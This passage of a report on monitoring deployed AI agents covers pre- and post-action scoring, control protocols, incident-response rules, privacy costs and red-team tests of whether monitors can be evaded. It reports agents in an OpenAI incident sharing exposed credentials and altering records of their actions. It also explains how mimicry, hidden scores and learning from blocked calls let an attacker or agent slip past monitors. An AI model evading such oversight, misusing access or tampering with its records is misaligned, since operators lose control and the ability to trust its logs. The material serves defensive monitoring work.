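Revoking an agent's own credentials may not be enough either. In the July intrusion, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI could not have cancelled those by cutting off its agents' accounts.

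### Scoring before or after an action

A monitor can score an action before it runs, while the agent waits, or afterwards from the logs. Auto mode checks risky tool calls in advance, while Google's Agent Anomaly Detection analyses the logs. With scoring afterwards, the agent keeps working during the delay and completes

n = r × t

actions, where r is the number of actions per hour and t is the time in hours between the first bad action and the moment the agent stops.

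Suppose an agent makes a tool call every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, and one call in 50 is irreversible. That call rate is realistic for a busy agent. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of 163 an hour, although many agents shared that work.

| Delay before the agent stops | Calls completed | Irreversible calls |
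|---|---|---|
| None (scored in advance) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 3 | 0.06 |
| 30 minutes | 90 | 1.8 |
| 1 hour | 180 | 3.6 |
| 12 hours, overnight | 2,160 | 43 |

Scoring every call before it runs removes the delay for any bad call that the monitor recognises, but it slows all the agent's work. If each check takes three seconds and the agent makes 180 calls an hour, checking them all adds nine minutes to each hour of work. Checking only the irreversible calls adds about 11 seconds. It therefore makes sense to score irreversible calls before they run and most others afterwards.

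In the earlier worked example, the shop agent's running total passed the alarm threshold on the call that uploaded the customer list. A monitor that updates the total before each call runs can keep the file inside the company, but one that works from the logs raises the alarm after the file has left.

Scoring an action after it runs is still useful, because the result is often more informative than the request. A search of the customer database may look harmless until it returns 40,000 records. Scoring afterwards also gives a slower reviewer time to read the rest of the trace.

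For reversible actions, the time limit for review should depend on how long they stay reversible. If the company keeps deleted files for 30 days, a reviewer can look at a suspicious deletion the next morning. An operator can also make more actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and security agencies from four other countries published guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). As quoted by TinyFish, it advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until methods for testing agents mature.

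### Scores inside a control protocol

A control protocol is a set of rules for what an untrusted AI system may do, who checks it and what happens when a check fails. "Untrusted" means that the operator plans for misbehaviour even if nobody suspects any. A protocol that needs no score might let a purchasing agent read any supplier's catalogue and place orders of up to €500, require a manager's approval for larger orders, and block every site that isn't on an approved list.

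A passive score is useful for decisions that the fixed rules leave open, such as which sessions people should read. Reviewers can start with the highest-scoring sessions and keep some time for randomly chosen ones.

A high score can also trigger a restricted mode, in which the agent may continue to read and draft but not send, pay or delete. This limits the damage while someone checks the alert, and a false alarm interrupts less work than it would under a full pause. Operators can also use the score to decide which evidence to keep. An operator who normally deletes full prompts after a week could automatically retain them for high-scoring sessions.

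The score should not replace permissions or the approval of irreversible actions, because it measures how unusual an action is rather than whether the agent has the authority to take it. A fraudulent refund made through routine steps can score 0. If the agent needs a manager's approval for any refund above €200, the manager has a chance to catch the fraud.

For the same reason, a low score should not earn an agent more access. In the earlier example of a million sessions, about 1 in 99,000 unflagged sessions was bad, a tenth of the rate for all sessions. But if the extra access raises the possible loss from €300 to €300,000, the expected loss per session rises from €0.03 to about €3, even after allowing for the low score. An agent's record on minor tasks is also weak evidence of what it would do with access to something valuable.

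### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July incident, OpenAI changed its procedures so that its monitors page researchers and security engineers when they flag a model's action as misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the monitoring tools are designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between detection and the decision to pause.

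The most useful part of the rule is that the activity stops by default. Since the incident, someone has to justify continuing a run rather than stopping it, so a run is less likely to continue through the night just because nobody intervened.

If the rule had applied on 19 July, its deadline would have passed about five hours before the first shutdowns, assuming the alert had paged someone immediately and counted as one of the most severe. The rule might also have changed the 27 June decision to let a flagged run continue, because finding the source of an alert does not show that the alert is false. But the rule would have helped only if OpenAI had ranked that run's alert as severe enough.

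Thirty minutes is a long time for an agent that can make payments, since the agent in the table above would complete 90 calls in that time. Other operators could copy the default but hold irreversible actions from the moment of the alert, to reduce the risk during the responder's thirty minutes.

OpenAI has made its rules clearer about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is working towards a system with several levels of response, including automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automatic shutdown would avoid the wait for a responder, but nobody would be there to dismiss false alarms first, so the monitor would need higher precision than it does for paging someone.

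### Microsoft Entra's agent detections

Microsoft Entra, which many companies use to manage logins and access, treats AI agents as a separate kind of identity. Microsoft describes how its ID Protection service establishes a baseline of each agent's activity and marks the agent as risky when it departs from that baseline. As of May 2026, there were six detections:

- access to resources the agent doesn't usually use
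- a sudden rise in sign-ins
- failed attempts to reach resources it isn't authorised to use
- a sign-in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky
- activity that matches known attack patterns
- an administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised

All six are "offline" detections, which Entra calculates after the activity instead of during the sign-in, so they can limit what the agent does next but can't prevent the action that triggered them. They cover stolen credentials fairly well and also cover some kinds of overreach. They would not detect a harmful email sent from a mailbox that the agent uses every day.

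Entra's detections flag risky agents but don't block them. To block them, an administrator has to write rules such as "block any agent whose risk is high" in a separate feature, Conditional Access. Microsoft warns that Entra grants every agent's request for access unless such a rule blocks it. A rule for agent identities doesn't cover the user accounts that some agents have, so those accounts need their own rule.

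A rule that blocks agents for behaving anomalously can block legitimate agents, because a legitimate agent can behave anomalously when it has a new task. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* recommends using the two features together, but it is too optimistic in stating that legitimate agents are unaffected because the rule blocks only agents that behave anomalously. Microsoft's own system has a button for marking false positives.

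An administrator who investigates a risky agent has four options. "Confirm compromise" sets the risk to high, which triggers any rule that blocks high-risk agents. "Disable" prevents all the agent's sign-ins. "Confirm safe" and "Dismiss risk" both clear the risk, but "Confirm safe" also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. The administrator should therefore dismiss the risk when the activity is legitimate but rare. For example, if the shop agent exports the customer list for the auditors, the next export of that list could be theft.

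### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents in 2026 that are relevant to these choices. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found broad agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems after release, but described best practices, validated methods and even common terms as still emerging. Their open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. They don't recommend a threshold or response time.

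NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is a more practical, voluntary guide to incidents in which agents act against their operator's rules. It is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It uses the term "super intelligence", but defines an agent in the ordinary way, as a generative model with software that lets it use tools.

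Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Operators should write a policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, build software to enforce it automatically, and be able to block or terminate an agent quickly. They should also agree on severity scores in advance and run drills. Before restarting the agents, they should verify and strengthen containment. OpenAI's agents soon regained internet access after it restarted them in July, which supports this last practice.

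The guide defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that result from planted instructions don't count, because an attacker instructed them. This distinction is useful in a later investigation, but in the first few minutes a responder often can't tell whether an agent is acting on its own or following an attacker's instructions, so the same procedure should cover both cases.

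The new definition covers harm caused by an authorised agent. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing US definitions of a security incident do not fit this case, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). One of those definitions covers threats to information "without lawful authority", but an agent's operator has usually given it the access it misuses.

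NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of duties among model developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that division is clearer, a company that runs agents should assume that it has to stop them itself.

Two workshop presentations give practical advice on preparing for this. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, points out in its *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Every system therefore needs a short-term containment plan before release, with a named decision-maker and guidance on when to keep watching and when to intervene. Watching for longer may reveal what an attacker wants, but the agent remains active in the meantime. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends working out beforehand which parts of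 a system the company can isolate without stopping its business, and what it would lose by doing nothing.

### When the scorer fails

On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot-scoring system disrupted much of the company's network for about three hours. In a post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a change in database permissions. The scoring model relies on a file that lists the request traits, or features, it uses. A database query builds a new file every few minutes, and after the change the query returned duplicate entries. About 60 features were in use, and the software that routes traffic had room for 200, but the faulty file exceeded that limit.

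The effect depended on which version of the routing software a customer used. The newer version failed, and visitors got error pages. The older version kept traffic moving but gave every request a bot score of 0, which means "not computed". A rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks 0, so sites with rules for blocking bots turned away many real people. Sites on the older version that didn't use the score in their rules were unaffected.

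Some parts of the database still produced good files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which made the fault hard to diagnose. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, but the team wasn't confident that the file was the cause until about two hours later. The team then restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

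An operator of AI agents needs a way to stop them that works even if the monitor is down. During a Cloudflare outage, for example, most customers couldn't log in to the company's control panel because the login page uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare challenge system that had also failed.

Cloudflare responded by planning to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches that quickly turn off individual features. An agent monitor needs the same precautions. The operator can test a new baseline or model on a few hundred sessions with known scores before it goes live, and should keep the previous version ready to restore.

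**Continuing or stopping without a score.** The operator has to decide in advance whether agents keep working when the monitor can't score them. Letting them continue is called failing open, and stopping them is called failing closed. Stopping an unscored session is worthwhile if

b × d × L > c

where b is the chance that the session is bad, d is the monitor's usual detection rate, L is the loss that detection would have prevented, and c is the cost of stopping the session.

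With b = 1/10,000 and d = 0.9, the left side is €27 for an agent that could lose €300,000 and less than €0.03 for one that could lose €300. If stopping a session costs €2 in delayed work, the operator should stop the first agent and let the other continue.

The restricted mode is between the two. It suits most business agents because a three-hour outage then delays some payments and emails but doesn't halt everything. The fixed permissions should stay in force throughout the outage, so the software that enforces them must not depend on the scorer.

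The formula assumes that the outage is unrelated to the agents. That is plausible when every agent loses its score at once, as in Cloudflare's case. If only one agent loses its score, b is probably much higher than usual, and the operator should pause that agent until someone has found the cause.

A scorer can also fail by flagging everything, and automatic pauses would then cause an outage. The operator can limit automatic pauses to, for example, 20 an hour. Once the limit is reached, the system pages a person and puts any further flagged agents into the restricted mode. Releasing them would be dangerous because hundreds of simultaneous alerts can be real, as they would have been at OpenAI in July.

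People under pressure may also create workarounds. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies after the Cloudflare outage, including who approved emergency changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. If staff switch off an agent's monitoring to get through an outage, someone should have the job of switching it back on.

### A response table for one agent

In an example that again uses invented numbers, the shop's support agent handles 10,000 sessions a month. Its running total reaches 4 in 1% of clean sessions, 8 in 0.1% and 12 in 0.01%, so the operator can expect about 100 false alerts a month, of which about ten reach 8 and one reaches 12. The monitor updates the total before each call runs. Whatever the score, the agent cannot upload files to unlisted sites, and refunds above €200 need the support supervisor's approval.

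| Running total | Action | Time limit | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Log the score and review 50 random sessions a month | One month | Quality reviewer |
| 4 to below 8 | Hold the call and restrict the session to reading and drafting | Review within 30 minutes in opening hours, otherwise the next morning | Support supervisor |
| 8 to below 12 | Pause the agent and save the full trace | Respond within 15 minutes, at any hour; the agent stays paused until cleared | On-call security engineer |
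| 12 or above | Pause the agent, save the trace and revoke its credentials | Automatic, within one minute; respond within 15 minutes | On-call security engineer; the head of support approves the restart |
| No score, all agents | Restrict every session to reading and drafting | Restore the previous version of the scorer within one hour | On-call platform engineer |
| No score, this agent only | Pause the agent | Respond within 15 minutes | On-call security engineer |

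When the agent tries to export the customer list, its total reaches 4.91. The system holds the export, and the supervisor checks whether anyone asked for it. If the supervisor approves the export by mistake and the agent then tries to upload the file, the fixed rule blocks the upload. The attempt also raises the total to 9.82, which pauses the agent and pages an engineer.

The restricted mode should last until the supervisor lifts it, even if the total falls. In the earlier example, a few ordinary calls between the export and the upload kept the total below 8, so no alarm sounded. Under this rule, the agent would still be in restricted mode when it tried to upload the file.

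The auditors' yearly export would cause the same hold, which would delay it briefly. A reply that includes another customer's address would still score 0, and the quality reviewer would have only a 1 in 200 chance of reading that session.

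## Testing whether the monitor can be evaded

The reply with the wrong customer's address scores 0 by accident, but an attacker or agent that understood the score could keep it low on purpose. Operators therefore need to know how far the detection rate falls when someone tries to evade the monitor. Most of the evidence comes from websites, where people running bots have tried to evade detection for years.

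### Evasion on the web

To measure evasion, researchers have to know which visits come from bots without relying on the detector they are testing. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought traffic from 20 services that advertised realistic visitors. They gave each service a different secret address on a test site, so any request to that address had to come from that service. The site ran two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD.

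The services sent 507,080 requests between September and November 2023. DataDome missed 44.56% of them and BotD missed 52.93% (the paper's abstract swaps the two figures). DataDome advertised an overall accuracy of 99% and BotD 99.5%. Those figures did not predict how well the products would detect bots built to avoid detection, though they may have been accurate for the traffic on which the vendors measured them.

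Evasion rates for individual services varied widely around the averages. One service got 2.56% of its requests past DataDome, and another got 97.12% past it. The two detectors also missed different bots. For example, one service got all of its requests past BotD but only 11.14% past DataDome, so a site that ran both would have caught most of them.

Disguising a bot can also make it easier to detect. The bots changed details that their browsers reported, and the changed details often contradicted one another. Rules that checked for these contradictions cut the number of requests DataDome missed by 48.11% and the number BotD missed by 44.95%. However, the rules also wrongly flagged 3.16% of real users' traffic.

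Soon after reCAPTCHA v3 was released, *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported a success rate above 90% for a program that learned to attack it by trial and error. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study that used the reCAPTCHA score as the training signal over months of real interaction and reached success rates of up to 99.6%. An attacker who can see a score can practise against it, which is a good reason not to show an agent its own risk score.

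Those rates are weak evidence about today's reCAPTCHA. Ousat and colleagues tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services. All seven succeeded in every trial against reCAPTCHA v2, which can show a puzzle, but their success rates against v3's default threshold averaged 23% and ranged from 0% to 63%.

AI agents' results varied more with v3. The same agent failed all 20 attempts or passed at least 18, depending only on the identity its browser presented. A detector that trusts an established identity is a poor model for monitoring a company's own agents, because a hijacked agent already has one.

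### Whether detectors recognise AI agents

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) ran seven browsing agents 1,000 times each on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. It compared the agents with 56 students. Cloudflare's free bot controls, which are more basic than its paid bot score, blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself. The researchers' own classifier, which used typing, scrolling and mouse movement, distinguished all seven from people and from each other almost perfectly.

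None of the agents appeared to be trying to avoid detection, though, and the classifier was tested on the same tasks it was trained on. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding technical details of the browser to its inputs kept the score above 0.93.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to test sites with different defences, including reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence in at least one configuration, but details of the connection and browser still distinguished all six from people. Stealth modes often made detection easier. For example, one agent passed reCAPTCHA v3 in normal mode but failed in stealth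 mode. The human visits all came from the researchers' two computers, so visitors to a real site would probably be harder to distinguish from agents.

Both studies suggest that a good enough detector can recognise AI agents. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* by building an agent designed to avoid detection. The published FP-Agent classifier labelled all 30 of the new agent's sessions as human, though it had labelled none of the study's ordinary automated sessions that way. Another published detector, AgentShield, flagged all 139 runs by ordinary agents and none of the 10 by the new one.

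Freely available imitation tools also passed FP-Agent, even though their imitation was poor enough that a classifier trained to recognise their mouse movements could separate them from human ones with an AUC above 0.99. FP-Agent had apparently learned only how its seven agents differed from the students, rather than how to recognise a person in general.

Nilforushan and colleagues also tried their agent on 80 tasks at live websites with commercial defences, and it reached the page in 71 of them (89%). The best earlier product had reached it in 77%, and the simplest set-up in 2%. The earlier runs took place on different dates, and the test counted access to the page rather than completion of the task. A vendor who tested only against the simplest set-up would have concluded that these defences stop 98% of bots.

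Retraining improved detection, but it remained weak. Classifiers trained on cruder imitators did no better than chance on the new agent's typing and mouse movements, with an AUC of about 0.5. Classifiers trained on the new agent's own output reached 0.68 for typing and 0.72 for the mouse. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a detection rate of about 7% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector that combined the many movements in a session could do better. The pauses between the agent's actions also still differed from a person's.

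### Why ordinary-looking behaviour passes

An anomaly detector measures distance from a baseline rather than harm, so anything that stays close enough to the baseline will pass. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a mimicry attack. The idea goes back at least to *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). *SoK* (2026), a review of such detectors, cites that paper and a 2023 successor aimed at newer detectors.

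The original target was stide, a method that compares short sequences of a program's system calls with sequences from normal use. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* defends this kind of detector on the grounds that every intrusion in its data contained many unusual sequences, all of which an attacker would have to disguise. This argument is reasonable for those intrusions, but an attacker who plans around the detector can look for a route with fewer unusual steps.

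Two newer detectors held up well in mimicry tests. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports that mimicry had defeated several earlier systems, but that its own detector's performance stayed stable because it learns what is normal for each identity, so harmless-looking activity that doesn't fit the identity makes an alert more likely. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) added up to 4,000 fake events to its test data. Its detector's correct detections fell from 15 to 14, and false positives rose from 0 to 3. Both papers used an existing attack rather than one designed against the new detector, so neither result shows how well the detectors would work against an attacker who adapts.

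The best defence against an attacker who imitates normal behaviour is that imitation is slow. Suppose someone hijacks the shop's support agent to steal the details of 100,000 customers. A single export takes seconds, but it brings the running total to 4.91 and the monitor holds the call. One extra customer lookup per session would look ordinary, but at 10,000 sessions a month the theft would take ten months. Every session would also contain the same unexplained lookup, so a reviewer who reads 50 random sessions a month would have 50 chances to notice it in the first month.

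An agent can't reach some goals through actions that look ordinary. If it never uploads files or changes permissions in its normal work, doing either is unusual. This is another reason to give agents narrow jobs, because a coding agent that runs all kinds of commands every day can do much more harm without leaving its baseline.

Some evidence suggests that agents can imitate humans with little extra effort. Zhu, Zheng and Yu (2026) found in *Turing Test on Screen* that AI agents operating phones could imitate human touch without getting worse at their tasks. Ousat and colleagues found no measurable extra cost per attempt once an agent's browser had a trusted identity. But these agents had to disguise only who or what was acting, because their tasks, such as logging in, were already ordinary. The thief in the shop example has to disguise the task itself, which accounts for the ten months.

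Having to imitate normal behaviour hinders bulk theft much more than it hinders a single act that already looks normal, such as a fraudulent refund.

### How agents differ from bots as adversaries

A hijacked agent can evade behavioural scoring more easily than a web bot can, because the bot has to imitate a person while the agent still has its usual model, software and pace. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) identified which of 14 models was operating a browser from its clicks, scrolling and timing, with F1 scores as high as 96%. The pattern depended on the combination of the model and the software around it. It might therefore reveal a stolen key in use by different software, but planted instructions change neither the model nor the software. To catch those, the monitor has to examine what the agent is doing rather than how it clicks, scrolls and times its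 actions.

An agent may also know more about the monitor than a bot operator knows about Cloudflare's. It may have read the company's security documentation, or learned in training how common monitors work. Even if the score is secret, the agent learns from each blocked action because it can see that the call failed. It learns more when the monitor explains the block, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

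In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared discoveries with one another, and some of them altered records of their actions. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not see any successful edits to the original logs.

An agent's operator has more control than a website, which can't inspect a visitor's computer or decide which programs run on it. The operator chooses the agent's tools, issues its credentials and can store its logs where the agent can't reach them. After the July incident, OpenAI could revoke the agents' credentials and quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible, whereas when a website blocks a bot, the bot's owner can return with a new one. The operator can also run the same agent from the same starting point hundreds of times, which makes evasion much easier to test.

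### Running the test

The operator should first freeze the monitor and set its threshold at a false-positive rate the reviewers can handle, such as 0.1%. Otherwise the builders could raise the detection rate by flagging more sessions. The held-out clean sessions used to set the threshold should be recent and include legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as the auditors' export.

The testers should not be the people who built the monitor, because builders tend to test for the attacks they had in mind. One version of the test gives the testers only what an agent or outsider could learn, and another gives them the full design. If the monitor does well in the first and badly in the second, it depends on secrecy, and a leaked document could make it ineffective.

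The testers plant cases in an isolated copy of the system, as in the earlier test of the detection rate. This copy has invented customers and no route to real accounts. Each case needs a definite goal, such as sending the customer list to an outside machine or redirecting a refund. Someone should check at the receiving end whether the attempt worked, since avoiding the alarm by abandoning the goal is not a successful evasion. Nilforushan and colleagues applied a similar rule in their AgentShield test, counting a run as complete only if the server confirmed that every field of the form was correct.

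A person outside both teams should keep the list of planted sessions. The list shows which sessions are bad without relying on the monitor or its reviewers, as the secret web addresses did in Venugopalan and colleagues' study.

After each round, the testers learn which cases the monitor caught and change their approach. The monitor stays the same for the first few rounds. The builders then retrain it on the cases so far and reset its threshold so that the false-positive rate on fresh clean sessions matches the original, and the testers begin again. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, their fixed classifier became much less accurate, but a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the lost accuracy. Testing only the fixed classifier would have made the method look weaker than it was. The rounds after retraining give the testers a chance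 to respond to the new monitor.

The results below are invented. Each round has 40 new cases that achieve their goal unless the monitor stops them, and the false-positive rate is 0.1% throughout. In round 4, the testers repeat their round 3 approach against the retrained monitor, and in round 5 they adapt again.

| Round | Monitor | Cases caught | Detection rate (95% interval) | Median time to detection |
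|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 36 | 90% (77–96%) | 2 minutes |
| 2 | Original | 26 | 65% (50–78%) | 11 minutes |
| 3 | Original | 16 | 40% (26–55%) | None |
| 4 | Retrained | 28 | 70% (55–82%) | 9 minutes |
| 5 | Retrained | 22 | 55% (40–69%) | 35 minutes |

The median detection time covers all 40 cases and counts missed cases as never detected. Round 3 has no median because more than half of its cases escaped. Averaging only the caught cases would be misleading, because a monitor that instantly caught a few clumsy attempts and missed the rest would look very fast.

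### Reading the results

The detection rate in round 1 estimates how well the monitor would catch an agent that isn't trying to hide, which may describe most real incidents. The rate in round 3 is a better estimate for a determined attacker. A vendor who reported only round 1 could truthfully advertise 90% detection for a monitor whose rate falls to 40% after the attacker has had two rounds of practice.

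Retraining was worthwhile, because it raised detection from 40% to 70% against the same approach. The later fall to 55% suggests that part of the gain was temporary, but the difference between rounds 4 and 5 is only six cases, and the intervals overlap heavily. The operator would need more cases before concluding that the testers had found a new weakness.

The operator should also check what the agent did in the cases the monitor missed. If the agent took a week to copy a few records in each of the 24 cases missed in round 3, the monitor was still limiting the damage. If the agent redirected refunds within two minutes, requiring approval for changed account numbers would be better than continuing to adjust the score.

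If the monitor instead catches all 40 cases in every round, the miss rate in any one round could still be as high as about 7%, by the earlier rule. That limit applies only to attempts like the testers' own, and a more capable model may find a route that none of them thought of. FP-Agent's near-perfect results appeared in May 2026, and by November Nilforushan and colleagues had an agent that passed the same classifier in all 30 sessions.

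The classifier may fail to flag a new model as unfamiliar. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving each of their 14 models out of the training data in turn. For most models, the classifier did only somewhat better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks.

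Operators can build in some margin by making the test harder for the monitor than real use. They can give testers the strongest model available, even if the company's agents run on a weaker one, along with the monitor's full design and many more attempts than a real attacker would get. If the testers still fail to evade the monitor, it is more likely to cope with the next upgrade to the agents' model, although nobody can say how large an upgrade the margin covers.

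The operator should repeat the test whenever the agent's model or tools change, and keep the old cases as a minimum check. Each result should state which models the testers used and how many hours they spent, because catching 40 out of 40 evasion attempts is much weaker evidence after an afternoon of testing than after a month.

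## Limiting the cost to privacy

An evasion test can use invented customers, but a monitor in daily use records information about real people, many of whom have never heard of the agent. They include the user who instructs the agent, colleagues and customers named in the files it opens, and strangers mentioned on the web pages it reads.

### What one email session records

Suppose Maria, who arranges deliveries for a furniture shop, asks an agent to move Tomas's Friday delivery because she has a hospital appointment. The agent searches her mailbox, reads six messages and their attachments, checks the courier's website and sends Tomas a reply. The session takes a minute, and nothing goes wrong. One of the attachments it read lists the addresses of 340 customers, including Tomas, and another is a colleague's sick note.

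| Layer | What it stores | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and network logs | Maria's account, her home internet address, the time, the hosts contacted | When and where she works |
| Tool-call metadata | One search, six messages read, one page fetched, one email sent | How she spends her day, and whom she writes to if the log includes recipients |
| Operating-system events | The names of opened files, such as `sick_note_Lena.pdf` | That a colleague is ill |
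| Full prompts and outputs | The request, the emails and attachments, the courier's page, the reply | Maria's hospital visit, Lena's diagnosis, every customer's address |
| Reasoning text | The agent's notes on how to word the reply | Its guesses about why Maria needs a hospital |
| Internal activations | Numbers computed from all that text | Little without special tools, though the numbers still belong to Maria's session |

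The records cover at least 343 people: Maria, Lena, the 340 customers and a driver whose phone number is on the courier's website. Reasoning text can also create personal data that was not in any document. If the agent guesses from the clinic's name that Maria has cancer, the guess ends up in her employer's log whether or not it is right.

### What regulators objected to on the web

The French data-protection authority, CNIL, has ruled on silent scoring by websites. In March 2023 it fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000, partly for how it used Google's reCAPTCHA. According to CNIL's *Geolocation of rental scooters*, Cityscoot used the tool when customers created an account, logged in or reset a password. The tool collected details of their devices and software and sent them to Google. Cityscoot didn't tell customers or ask for their consent.

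French law, following an EU rule, generally requires consent before a company reads or stores information on someone's device, though securing a login for the user's benefit can be exempt. CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2023-023 of 29 December 2023* (2023) found that this exemption did not cover the CAPTCHA used by NS Cards France, a payment company, because the CAPTCHA's supplier also analysed the data for its own purposes. The English version redacts the supplier's name, but the terms it describes match those of reCAPTCHA in the Cityscoot case.

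NS Cards argued that its supplier's terms were too opaque for the supplier's customers to be blamed. CNIL disagreed because NS Cards had chosen the tool. A company that buys an agent monitor should expect to be held responsible too if the vendor uses the traces in unexpected ways.

The consent rule is less relevant to a monitor that reads a company's own server logs than the findings under the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law. Cityscoot recorded each rented scooter's location every 30 seconds to deal with thefts, accidents, complaints and traffic offences. CNIL examined each purpose and concluded that none justified so much detail. An operator who stores every prompt in case of an incident could face the same objection.

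NS Cards had also deleted no customer data since 2005, although it deactivated accounts after ten years. CNIL held that deactivating an account neither deletes nor anonymises the data in it. Moving old traces to cheaper storage wouldn't count as deletion either.

On 2 April 2026 Google changed its legal role in reCAPTCHA. Until then, Google largely decided for itself how and why it processed the data, according to heise online's *No more data collection frenzy*. Sheik (2026) announced in *Switching Google’s role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* that each website would become the controller, which makes those decisions, and Google would become a processor, which follows the website's instructions. Google now commits to using the data only to provide and maintain reCAPTCHA and keep it effective against new threats.

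The change narrows the extra purposes that counted against NS Cards, but it makes websites more responsible without obviously giving them more control. One customer replied to the announcement by asking how anyone could instruct Google under a contract that Google writes and customers can only accept. Another, who said they were a European data protection officer, preferred the new model but pointed out that a free standard service can't follow different instructions from every customer. *reCAPTCHA*, by the law firm Scheja & Partners, answers "Hardly" to the question of whether everything is now GDPR-compliant.

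Operators also still have an incentive to observe widely. Google recommends running reCAPTCHA v3 in the background of pages as well as on forms, because it works best with the most context. Agent monitors tend to improve with more context too, which means reading more of people's emails and files.

### Scoring with and without the content

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection supports only agents whose logs include prompts and responses, so Maria's request, the sick note and the 340 addresses would all be in the log before the first layer scored the session. Checking in stages reduces the amount of analysis, but not the amount of text the operator stores. A European shop would also need a legal basis for sending its customers' data to the US, where the service requires it to be stored.

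A monitor can instead score only metadata, as the tool-sequence score in the earlier worked example and Microsoft Entra's detections do. It can still catch loops and stolen keys, but it would miss planted instructions or a reply to Tomas with Lena's sick note attached.

An operator that doesn't store content can still recover some of the information in it by recording facts about it. The harness could check whether the recipient was already in the email thread, how many customer records an attachment contains and whether it comes from the personnel folder, then store only the answers. However, someone has to think of each question in advance, and nobody can recheck the answers after the text is gone.

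Metadata can be sensitive too. Cityscoot's location records contained no messages, yet CNIL called collecting them very intrusive because they could show where customers went and stopped.

### Storing and reading less

The most useful compromise is to score metadata first and keep a session's content only if it is flagged. In the earlier example of a million monthly sessions, at a 1% false-positive rate, the operator would keep the text of 10,089 sessions, about 99% less than if it kept everything. But it would lose the text of the ten bad sessions that the monitor missed, so nobody could learn from them later. At a 0.1% rate, it would keep the text of only 1,070 sessions but lose the text of 30 bad ones.

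The system also needs to store all text temporarily, because a flag on the fourth step of a session is hard to interpret without the first three. It is reasonable to keep the text for a day or two and then delete the unflagged sessions, provided the monitor has finished scoring by then.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes both approaches within one service for renting models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. Keeping all traffic means storing far more harmless text, but it makes it possible to search later for attacks that looked innocent at first.

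Keeping records only briefly limits what a thief or a curious employee can find, but it also destroys evidence of incidents that unfold slowly or are discovered late. At OpenAI, a strict 30-day rule would have deleted the trace of the agents' first note in the package store, and the deletion would have happened 16 days before the first security alert. Operators can exempt sessions under investigation, but only if somebody finds a reason to investigate before the deadline.

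Redaction removes names, addresses and account numbers before anyone reads the trace. If they are deleted, a reviewer can't see that a refund went to the wrong account. It is better to replace each value with a consistent code, so that the same address always appears as, say, `address_17`. The reviewer can then see that a reply went to an address outside the thread without learning whose it is. However, automatic redaction misses some details, and the events in a trace can identify someone even without a name. Coded data also remains personal data under the GDPR if someone can connect the codes to people.

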